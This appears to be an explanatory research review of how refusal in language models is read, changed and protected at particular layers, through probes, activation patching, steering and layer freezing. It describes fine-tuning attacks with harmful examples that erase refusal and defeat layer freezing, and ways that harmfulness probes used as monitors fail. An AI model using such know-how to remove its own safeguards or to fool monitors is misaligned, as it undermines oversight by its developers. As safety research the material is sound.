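# Safety interventions aimed at particular layers of a language model, and what they assume about where safety is computed

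## Layers, the residual stream and three meanings of "located"

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers further train most public models to refuse harmful requests. Several safety methods try to strengthen or preserve the results of that training by acting on chosen layers (depths) of the network. Some add a vector to the model's internal state at one layer while the model runs. Others freeze a band of layers while a customer fine-tunes the model (continues its training on new data). Others retrain the model to change its internal state at a set layer, either to block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) or to remove dangerous knowledge.

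Anyone who uses such a method has to choose which layers to target, and choosing them involves an assumption about where in the network the relevant computation happens. Papers express this assumption in phrases like "refusal is localized in the middle layers". Such a phrase can mean at least three things, and one of them can be true of a model while the others are false.

### How a layer updates the residual stream

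A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token position. The vector begins as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and then passes through a stack of layers: 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, 80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update in steps that combine to

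h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l. The attention output a(l) depends on a normalized copy of h(l), and the MLP output m(l) depends on a normalized copy of h(l) + a(l). Researchers call the running vector h the residual stream. Layer numbers start from 0 at the input, and a layer's relative depth is its number divided by the number of layers, so layer 16 of a 32-layer model has a relative depth of 0.5. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives a score for every possible next token.

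Applying the update again and again gives a sum:

h(l) = h(0) + [a(0) + m(0)] + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l−1) + m(l−1)]

The state at any depth is the embedding plus everything that the earlier layers have added. Suppose layer 10 adds a vector v. That vector is still a term in the sum at layer 20, and projecting the stream onto v's direction will recover it, provided that layers 11 to 19 added nothing along that direction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel in which information persists until some layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128, so different layers can use different subspaces without interfering with each other. *Talking Heads* traced such a channel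 in two language models, where early layers write features into a low-rank subspace and later layers read them out.

Layers do sometimes delete information from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that read some content and write its negative, apparently to free up room. Csordás and colleagues looked for deletion on a larger scale in Llama 3.1 70B by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it is added to. A negative value suggests that the layer erases existing features, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens them. The values were negative through much of the first half of the network and turned positive around the middle. They caution that this interpretation is less secure if features share dimensions, as many researchers believe they do.

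Content can also survive in a changed form. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call this representational drift. They fitted a separate linear map (plus a constant) for each layer to translate its state into the form that the output matrix takes as input. A map fitted at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with a modest loss, and the loss tended to grow as the statistics of the two layers' states diverged. So if a readout succeeds at layer 10 but fails at layer 25, the failure is weak evidence that the information has gone.

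### Stages, or revisions of a shared state

In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that successive layers refine a single estimate of the same features in networks with residual connections, the additive links in the update equation. They collected evidence that these networks don't fit an older account, in which every layer builds a new and more abstract representation from the one below. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer image classifier without residual connections raised the error on a ten-class task to about 90%, which is chance. Removing a layer from a residual network raised the error only slightly, and even shuffling layers raised it only gradually.

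Language models show a similar tolerance. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and the altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. The exception was the first layer, whose removal wrecked the output. Yet the paper is also a standard source for the picture of layers as stages. It proposes that early layers assemble tokens into words and entities, the next layers build features from context, layers after the midpoint turn features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers sharpen the choice. The proposed boundaries are fuzzy, and the stages can overlap.

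Both pictures are possible because the update equation requires only that layers add to the stream, and training determines what they add. An addition in a new direction puts a new feature into the stream, and a run of layers that write one kind of feature will look like a stage. If the additions are small relative to h(l), then h(l+1) is close to h(l), the next layer receives nearly the same input as it would have without the addition, and the run looks like a series of revisions. A network can do both in different places. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found that residual networks tend to learn new representations in the first few layers and refine them in the higher ones. Csordás and colleagues report something close to this in Llama 3.1 70B, where skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the computation at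 later tokens but did affect the prediction at the current one. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, however, that a language model's intermediate layers rotate or suppress existing directions before later layers bring the stream back into line with the prediction.

These pictures have different implications for choosing a layer. If depth consists of stages, an intervention before the relevant stage may have nothing to act on, and one after it may come too late. If layers revise a shared state, neighbouring layers are more or less interchangeable, and one layer can take over work that another stops doing. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries of features trained on several layers at once, exist partly for this reason. Even where stages are real, they do not reliably occur at the same depth in different models. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem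 Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) found that the first stage of solving arithmetic word problems ends at a relative depth of 0.26–0.28 in a Llama and a Gemma model, but at 0.48 in a Qwen model.

Biologists faced this difficulty long before transformers existed. Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* describes two heuristics that scientists use to find mechanisms: decomposition separates a system into components, and localization assigns particular tasks to them. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* treats localization as the mark of a mechanistic model. But localization can fail. It works best on systems that Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, whose parts interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other, so that one can study or damage one part without much disturbing the rest. Simon's 1962 essay, which Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*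 summarizes, uses this idea and hierarchy to analyze systems whose parts interact in a non-simple way. Silberstein and Chemero's *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* argues that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both heuristics. The transformer's architecture makes it doubtful that its layers are nearly decomposable. Each layer reads the sum of everything written before it, and Elhage and colleagues point out that one can multiply out the weights that directly connect any two layers, however far apart they are. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model nevertheless confines refusal to a few layers.

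### Acting on activations and acting on weights

An engineer can intervene at a layer by changing its activations, the state h(l) computed as the model processes a particular text. Steering adds αv to h(l), where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength. Ablation removes a component or a direction. Activation patching replaces the state with the corresponding state from another run or another model. None of these methods changes the weights, so the effect lasts only while the intervention is applied.

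Changing the weights, the numbers set during training, alters how the model processes every later input. Fine-tuning and most unlearning methods do this. Freezing is a defense in which whoever runs the training keeps the weights of certain layers fixed.

Patching the state at a layer and freezing that layer's weights test different things. The state at layer 15 is a running total to which all the earlier layers have contributed, whereas the weights of layer 15 govern only one term of that total. Patching in a healthy state at layer 15 therefore repairs the combined output of every layer up to that point. Freezing the layer's weights keeps only one function fixed, and the output of that function will still change if training alters the layers that feed it.

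### Refusal, over-refusal and harmfulness

The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model refuses. Most studies use string matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". Because a damaged model may produce such a phrase amid gibberish, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the answer be reasonably predictable under the original model, and calls answers that meet both conditions coherent refusals.

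Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test set is XSTest, which has harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. A method that makes a model refuse everything gets a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests, so that rate should be reported together with the over-refusal rate. One repair that Lee and colleagues tried brought refusal of harmful requests to 0.98 and over-refusal to 0.66.

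Harmfulness scores come from a separate classifier, often a version of Llama Guard, that labels the model's answer safe or unsafe. An answer can be safe without being a refusal, so these scores can differ from refusal scores. Lee and colleagues found that the two measures disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, a little over a tenth. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer matched no refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe. A defence can therefore look useless when measured by refusals and partly effective when measured by harmfulness.

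### Readable, changeable, protectable

The claim that safety is located at layer l can mean three things. Safety may be readable there, meaning that a simple classifier (a probe) trained on the state at layer l can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or predict whether the model will refuse or comply. It may be changeable there, meaning that an intervention on the state at layer l switches refusal on or off. Or it may be protectable there, meaning that refusal survives fine-tuning as long as the weights of layer l, or of a band of layers around it, stay fixed. The defence built on "safety layers", a contiguous band said to carry a model's recognition of harmful requests, depends on safety being protectable, but the evidence offered for a location is often that safety is readable or changeable there.

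Lee and colleagues tested all three senses on one damaged model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a hundred harmful request-and-answer pairs, and its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful prompts fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.00. A probe they had trained on the intact model, applied unchanged, still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 89% to nearly 100% of the time across their Llama runs. Harmfulness therefore remained readable after refusal had disappeared. It is unclear how much this has to do with safety training, because base models that had not been trained to refuse separated the same prompts almost as well. A deployed monitor using the probe's original cut-off would also have had trouble. Across all six models in the study, scores had often shifted past that cut-off, and in 49 of 72 measurements it classified at most 60% of prompts correctly.

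*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a probe's reading can differ from the model's behaviour. In three chat models, states at the last token of the user's instruction clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, while states at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing tokens, clustered by whether the model would refuse. The researchers then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the state along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes", while pushing it along the refusal direction still produced a "No". A probe that detects harm may therefore be reading a quantity that refusal does not have to depend on. The results also show that a location needs a token position as well as a layer number.

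To find out where refusal could be changed, Lee and colleagues ran the intact and the damaged Llama on identical tokens. They overwrote the damaged model's state with the intact model's, one layer at a time, for the prompt and every token generated after it. Patches at shallow layers did little. Layer 15, at a relative depth of 0.47, was the shallowest layer where a patch restored at least half of the most refusal that patching could restore, and the paper calls this the transition depth. A patch taken from an unrelated harmless prompt left refusal near zero, so the effect depended on which state was patched in. Writing only the intact model's refusal direction back into the damaged layers recovered little, so the whole state was needed as well. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in general terms that a direction that steers refusal may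 not be the only way a model represents it.

Being able to change a behaviour at a layer does not mean the behaviour can be read there, either. A vector added at layer 5 stays in the residual stream until something cancels it, so steering there could succeed even if only layer 20 acts on the vector and a probe at layer 5 finds no trace of the behaviour in an ordinary run. Successful steering shows that some later layer responds to the vector, but not that layer 5 normally supplies it.

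Refusal was not located in the protectable sense when Lee and colleagues tested it. They froze layers 0 to 17, which include the transition depth and some layers above it, and repeated the fine-tuning on the remaining layers. Refusal ended at 0.00 to 0.01, the same as with no freeze. Patching the new model showed that the transition depth had moved up to layer 27 or 28, so training had disrupted refusal at a different depth. The result depends on the number of harmful examples, since the same freeze did preserve refusal when there were five or ten.

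Successful protection also does not show where refusal could be changed. In OLMo-2-13B, a 40-layer model, freezing layers 0 to 20, the layers that patching identified, left refusal at 0.00 to 0.01. Freezing everything except the top four layers kept it at 0.57 to 0.69, but that boundary is about fifteen layers higher than the patching result had suggested. A freeze that large might work only because it leaves the attacker few weights to train. A matched control, which freezes the same number of layers elsewhere, can rule this out. When Lee and colleagues left only the bottom four layers of the same model trainable, refusal fell to 0.01–0.03, so in this case the position of the frozen layers mattered as well as their number.

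## Measuring a behaviour layer by layer

A layer-sensitivity curve plots a measured effect against the layer at which a researcher reads the residual stream or intervenes in the network. Most such curves come from five procedures that measure different quantities, so two curves for the same model can single out different layers without either being wrong.

| Procedure | Quantity plotted for each layer | Sense of "located" | Main control |
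|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | How well a classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts | Readable | A classifier that sees only the words; the same probe on a never-aligned base model |
| Similarity gap | Extra angle between a harmful and a harmless prompt | Readable | As for a probe |
| Activation patching | Share of the behaviour that a patch restores | Changeable | A patch from an unrelated prompt |
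| Steering or ablation | Change in behaviour after adding or removing a direction | Changeable | A random vector of equal length |
| Scaling or transplanting weights | Change in behaviour after altering the layer's weights | Changeable, through the weights | The same alteration to the same number of layers elsewhere |

None of the five shows that safety is protectable at a layer. That takes a fine-tuning run with the layer frozen.

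### Probes and similarity gaps

A linear probe at layer l gives each prompt a score:

s(l) = w(l) · h(l) + b(l)

The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on labelled prompts, usually using the state at the last token, and then tests the probe on prompts not used for fitting. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Probing requires access to the activations and a few hundred labelled prompts, but it takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

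Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in their wording. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, and it separated AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, from the everyday instructions in Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. A probe's score of 0.99 on that pair of datasets is therefore almost no evidence about the network. To reduce the difference in wording, they drew both kinds of prompt from a single source. The word classifier's score fell to 0.834–0.846, while probes on the intact Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 0.958–0.973.

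Some of that advantage comes from ordinary pretraining, so probes also need a base-model control. Lee and colleagues ran the same tokens through three aligned models and their base models. Probes scored 0.946–0.976 on the aligned models and 0.907–0.944 on the base models. At any given depth, the aligned models scored 0.026–0.043 higher, and only that difference can be attributed to alignment.

High accuracy on held-out prompts doesn't show that a probe detects harmfulness, since those prompts usually come from the same datasets as the training prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that exceeded 98% accuracy on such tests, but simple classifiers using single words and word pairs reached 84–100%. A Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on a different set of harmful prompts. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content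 of prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe correctly classed only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased them to remove the typical phrasing, the probe classed 96.0% correctly. Most of these probes read the last layer, and probes at other depths may rely less on phrasing. Without such tests, though, a layer-by-layer curve could be tracking phrasing at every layer.

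The similarity gap doesn't require a classifier. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compute, for each layer,

g(l) = average of [∠(n, m) − ∠(n, n′)]

where n and n′ are the last-token states for two harmless prompts, m is the state for a harmful one, and ∠ is the angle between two vectors. Every prompt sits inside the same template and ends with the same token, so the last-token vectors start out identical and any angle between them must arise inside the network. The researchers drew 500 random pairs from 100 prompts of each kind. The gap needs the same controls as a probe, because differences of wording or topic can also open an angle.

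The two measures can disagree about base models. Li and colleagues saw no noticeable gap in the three they examined, whereas Lee and colleagues' probes separated the prompts well. Some of the models and prompts differed, but geometry alone could produce such a disagreement. Suppose harmful prompts have the state (10, 0.5) and harmless ones (10, −0.5). The angle between them is under six degrees, which could easily be hidden by ordinary differences between prompts, yet a probe that uses the second coordinate separates them perfectly. A flat similarity curve is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks the information.

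### Patching one layer

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of a model. The researcher runs a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations, then runs a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt with one saved activation put in place of the model's own. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activation carries something that matters for the answer. The restored share is

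R(l) = [m(patched at l) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

where m is a measure of behaviour. Here it could be the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". R is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean behaviour completely.

The same design works with two models and one text. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps a layer's states between a base model and its tuned version, and measures the change in log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer). Lee and colleagues also use this design, patching from an intact model into a damaged one with the refusal rate as m.

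The interpretation of a patching curve depends on how much of each layer the patch replaced. Replacing the whole residual stream at every token carries over the results of all earlier layers, so a patch at the last layer restores the full output by construction. Such a curve is informative where it rises. Replacing only the output of one MLP tests just one of the terms that add up to the residual stream, and the resulting curve may have a peak or be flat. A peak in one paper is therefore not comparable to a rise in another if the two papers patched different amounts of the layer.

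What a patch tests also depends on its direction. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other, for instance when a second component does the same job.

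Patching can also change behaviour just by disturbing the model. The simplest check is to patch a run with its own state, which should change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, also recommends patching in unrelated states. Lee and colleagues used states from a different harmful request and from a harmless prompt. At layer 18, the intact model's state for the same request restored refusal to 0.90–0.95, its state for a different harmful request to 0.47–0.55, and its state for a harmless prompt to at most 0.07. At layer 27, the state for a different harmful request worked as well as the state for the same request, while the harmless state still did nothing. A researcher using only the harmless control could not have distinguished a state tied to the particular request from a general disposition to refuse.

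When researchers have many components to test, they often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from gradients instead of running the patch. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists known failures of this method, including effects that cancel out and a systematic bias from the attention softmax. A curve over whole layers needs only a few dozen patches per prompt, so there is little reason to accept these errors.

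### How the metric and the corruption change the answer

Zhang and Nanda varied the details of patching while keeping the model and the task fixed. In one experiment, they patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, as it completed factual sentences, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject of the sentence by adding random noise to its embeddings, the curve had a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with another one, as in the Eiffel Tower example, that peak no longer stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacement produced peaks up to four times as strong as noise did.

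They suspect that noise creates inputs unlike any in the model's training, and so disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. Some evidence comes from tests of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Under noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct these name-copying heads fully recovered the logit difference when a name had been replaced, but recovered only about half of it (0.49) when noise had been added.

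The choice of metric also changed the result. With replaced subjects, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability also can't fall below zero. If corruption has already pushed the probability of the right answer down to 0.03, a component that suppresses that answer can lower it by at most 0.03, and the experiment may miss the component. Refusal rate can't fall below zero either, so if a damaged model refuses nothing, measuring refusal rate after a patch can't reveal a layer that would suppress refusal further.

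Patching a window of layers also distorts the result. Patching three, five or ten MLPs together gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, while the single-layer curve had only a weak peak. A result from a window therefore applies to the whole window, not to the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, using the logit difference, and patching single layers before trying windows. The largest model they tested had six billion parameters.

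Later work supports part of this warning. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared two interventions on each attention and MLP output in GPT-2 small: swapping in the output from another prompt, and setting the output to zero. For each they computed

S = average of (Y − Y′)² / [2 × variance of Y]

where Y is the score of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, and Y′ is the same quantity after the intervention. In factual recall, the MLP in layer 0 ranked first of 24 components by the difference between the two values, but ninth when they ranked components by zeroing, and thirteenth by a gradient method. The choice of donor prompt mattered as well. The effect of swapping this MLP's output fell from 0.214 to 0.081 if the donor expressed the same relation, such as citizenship. For the attention in layer 9, the effect fell from 0.067 to 0.014 if the donor shared the same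 subject. So with donors that shared only the subject, the early MLP had about twelve times the effect of the later attention (0.172 against 0.014), while with donors that shared only the relation the two were nearly level.

The corrupted prompt partly determines what the experiment locates, as *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, also notes. Recent experiments vary this prompt deliberately. For the prompt "The number of a's in apple is", *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) changes the word, the letter or both. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the content of a multiple-choice answer or its symbol. A safety researcher who pairs a question about explosives with one about gardening may likewise find the layer that handles the topic instead of the one that handles harm.

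Results do not always depend on the metric. *Weight Patching* (2026) located heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with an internal similarity measure and again with KL divergence, which compares the model's full output distributions, and found nearly the same components on the task it checked. When Lee and colleagues set the threshold for the transition depth at a quarter, a half and three quarters of full recovery, all three gave layer 15 for their unrestricted attack on Llama. A separate set of training runs, patched at about every third layer, gave an average of 17 with a standard deviation of more than three layers, so the training run and the spacing of the measurements can matter more than the threshold. Zhang and Nanda's comparisons covered facts, names, arithmetic and code, and it is less well established how strongly refusal curves depend on the type of corruption.

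### Steering and ablating a direction

To make a steering or ablation curve, the researcher generates answers with and without the intervention at each layer and plots the change in the behaviour. Both interventions require a direction v, which is often the average hidden state on one kind of prompt minus the average on another. Steering also requires a strength α, which can affect the curve's shape: if the residual stream has a larger norm at deeper layers, adding the same vector makes a smaller relative change there.

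The control is a random vector v′ of the same length, added at the same layer with the same α. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's output, and the comparison shows how much of the effect is due to the specific direction being tested. The equivalent control for ablation is to remove a random direction, which left refusal unchanged in Lee and colleagues' tests. Someone should also read the answers, because automatic checks can miss broken text. Lee and colleagues' automatic check accepted 28,417 answers as coherent refusals, but 1,273 of them were degenerate text, and 90% of those came from a single steering control.

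Removing a whole component also means choosing what to put in its place. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that some studies use noise and others use zeros, with no agreed practice. *reward-lens* warns that zeros put the model in a state outside its normal range.

Steering can work where reading fails, and vice versa. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that vectors that make a model perform a task can work even where the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to an intermediate state, does not decode the answer. Patching one layer at a time recovered less on average in an instruction-tuned Gemma model (0.101) than in Llama models (0.275–0.295), although steering under matched conditions worked better in the Gemma model. The paper suggests that Gemma spreads the effect over more layers, in which case single-layer patching would understate it.

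### Scaling and transplanting weights

Scaling means multiplying the weights of a layer or band of layers by a factor α and measuring the change in behaviour. Li and colleagues use it to refine the boundaries of their safety layers, and keep α close to 1 because larger changes disrupt the model. The effect is not proportional to α. If a signal passes through two matrices in turn and both are scaled by 1.2, the output grows by a factor of 1.44.

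Transplanting copies the weights of layer l from one model into another with the same architecture, such as from an aligned model into its base model:

T(l) = m(host with the donor's layer l) − m(host)

The transplant brings in one layer's function alone, whereas an activation patch also brings in the results of computation in the layers below. The transplant is therefore better evidence about which layer supplies a behaviour. A null result is harder to interpret, because the donor's layer now receives input from layers it was not trained with.

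The matched control applies the same alteration to an equal number of layers elsewhere, but the changes may still differ in size. Lee and colleagues repaired damaged models by removing the two largest components of the harmful weight update, and refusal returned to 0.76–1.00 in four models. Removing two random components never raised it above 0.26. But the random components were not matched for size, so the comparison can't show that the particular directions mattered, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A control for scaling or transplanting should match the size of the weight change as well as the number of layers.

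### A high probe score where a patch does nothing

In a toy model, the residual stream has two coordinates, x for harmful content and r for refusal. By layer 9, x is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and r is 0 for both. In the intact model, layer 12 adds 4 to r whenever x is positive, and the model refuses if r ends above 2. Fine-tuning then damages layer 12 so that it adds nothing to r.

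A probe at layer 9 reads x perfectly in both models. Patching the intact model's layer 9 state into the damaged model during a harmful request replaces (1, 0) with (1, 0), so layer 12 still adds nothing and the model complies. Patching at layer 13 replaces (1, 0) with (1, 4), and the model refuses. Steering at layer 9 by increasing x has no effect, but adding 4 to r there restores refusal. If steering with one vector fails at a layer, another vector may therefore still work there.

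Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The probe at layer 9 had an AUROC of 0.958 in the intact model, but when Lee and colleagues patched that layer's state into the damaged model, refusal stayed at 0.00–0.01. Patching in the layer 15 state raised refusal to 0.77–0.91. The intact layers between these two points must add something that the damaged ones no longer supply. The probe could not detect the loss because the distinction it measures is already present at layer 9.

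A probe can also read information that the model has but does not use for a given output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which learned features in Gemma-2-2B feed a toxicity probe and which feed the choice of the next token. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and did not change the next token in any prompt. With a truthfulness probe, the same procedure changed the token 25% of the time, so the separation was less clean. The researchers chose these features because the tracing linked them to the probe and not to the token, so the toxicity result is partly a check on the tracing. The toxicity test also covered only one token, and the removed features might still affect a longer answer.

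## What the shape of a layer curve says about stages

Researchers often infer stages from the shape of a layer-sensitivity curve. A peak at layer 14 suggests the layers around it perform the relevant computation. A jump between layers 14 and 15 suggests the model computes something there, and a level stretch from layer 10 to layer 20 suggests those layers form one stage. Any of these inferences can be right, but a network without stages can produce the same shapes.

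### The evidence for stages

When Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped layers, the models kept 72–95% of their original predictions. The damage was low through the middle of the network and high at the ends. In some models, though not in GPT-2, swapping the last two layers was about as catastrophic as disturbing the first. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

They used this pattern to infer their four stages: detokenization (assembling words), feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. The deletion curve is flat across the second and third stages, so the boundary between them depends on other measurements. Probes for a word's meaning in context, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or a business, become more accurate up to the middle layers and then less accurate. Next-token predictions decoded from the early and middle layers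 remain very uncertain. Neurons whose output weights promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85, after which neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them.

The neuron counts are useful because they come from the weights alone, so the size of the residual stream can't distort them. But most of these measurements change too gradually to mark a boundary between stages. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and warn that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. Csordás and colleagues question one of the signs of detokenization, the gradual decline in attention to the previous five tokens. The decline might mean only that later heads attend further back or to more tokens.

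Belrose and colleagues ran a similar deletion test on Pythia 6.9B, and their results suggested gradual refinement. They replaced each of its 32 layers in turn with a step that does nothing. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, almost imperceptibly. They also compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that makes predictions worse. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with cosine similarities no larger than 0.05 in magnitude, but much stronger than expected by chance in so many dimensions. Layers at all depths therefore tended to improve the prediction, with no sign of a boundary between stages.

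Another of their results shows that an abrupt change between layers can be misleading. In Pythia 12B, the statistics of the residual stream seemed to change abruptly at layer 4, but the whole change came from two dimensions with very large values that appear at that layer. Without them, the remaining dimensions changed smoothly with depth. Lad and colleagues also cite blocks of similar layers as evidence for stages, but a few large dimensions could in principle produce such blocks too.

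The best evidence for a real boundary comes from Csordás and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream it is added to. This ratio held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, layers switched from erasing features to strengthening them, skipping a layer began to have little effect on later tokens, and the prediction decoded from each layer began to converge on the final one. A gradual trend would not explain several changes at one depth. However, the measurements are not fully independent, since a layer that changes the stream less will also tend to disturb later layers less. In addition, most of the results come from ten grade-school maths problems.

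### Later work on how models use their depth

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guess, then refine" process. The predictions decoded from early layers are mostly common words, and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. The number of layers this takes varies within an answer. When a fact takes several tokens to state, the first token needs more layers than the rest.

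Task difficulty seems to matter less. Csordás and colleagues found no shift to deeper layers on harder maths problems or on questions requiring more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers a model uses effectively stays about the same as models grow, and is largely the same for easy language questions and competition mathematics. Training models to reason at length did not noticeably increase it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that, in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task, the effect of difficulty depended on how the models were trained. Models trained under constraints that preserved their general language ability did not reach plausible predictions sooner on easier problems, but they did begin integrating information earlier in the network.

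Other work suggests that stages and interchangeable layers can coexist. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that part of a language model's loss shrinks in inverse proportion to its number of layers. It argues that this is probably because most layers do similar things and the network averages out their errors, as an ensemble would. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) attributes this behaviour to the nonlinearity of attention. But when the first paper traced how a model completes factual statements, two groups of layers with different functions stood out. Averaging could still happen within each group. This tracing method normally corrupts the subject of the statement with random noise, which Zhang and Nanda found can exaggerate how much particular layers stand out.

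The curve's shape also varies with the type of model. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) skipped layers in models trained on protein sequences. As in language models, skipping early layers usually disturbed the rest of the computation more than skipping late ones. But the models that don't generate their output one token at a time had two regions where skipping layers had little effect, one early and one late.

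These experiments measured ordinary text prediction, mathematics, factual recall and protein modelling, not refusal, so a boundary found in them may not be a boundary for safety.

### A peak in a network without stages

The following toy model is an illustration, not an experimental result. Suppose that each of a network's L layers adds the same amount to a signal for some behaviour. A steering vector taken from layer l then carries a fraction l/L of the full signal. Suppose also that the vector changes behaviour only through the layers that come after it, and that each of them responds equally. A fraction 1 − l/L of the possible response is still available at layer l, so the effect of steering there is

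E(l) = (l/L)(1 − l/L)

In a 32-layer network, E is 0.19 at layers 8 and 24 and 0.25 at layer 16. The curve peaks halfway up even though every layer does the same thing, because the signal is more fully formed at later layers but fewer layers remain to respond to it. A steering scan that gets its best results near the middle therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has a stage there.

Small changes to the assumptions move the peak, even when no layer is special. The best layer is 11 if the response depends on the square of the fraction of layers remaining, and 21 if the usefulness of the vector instead grows with the square of the fraction of layers completed.

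The toy model also weakens the argument for stages based on different models peaking at the same relative depth, because E peaks at 0.5 whether L is 32 or 80. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of a small Qwen model to each layer of a larger one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. That could be true whether the computation is a sequence of stages or a gradual build-up.

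### Growth of the residual stream

The norm, or length, of the residual stream usually increases with depth. A steering vector with norm 5 is 50% as long as a residual stream vector with norm 10, but only 5% as long as one with norm 100. A researcher who adds the same vector at every layer may therefore be testing a much stronger intervention in early layers than in late ones.

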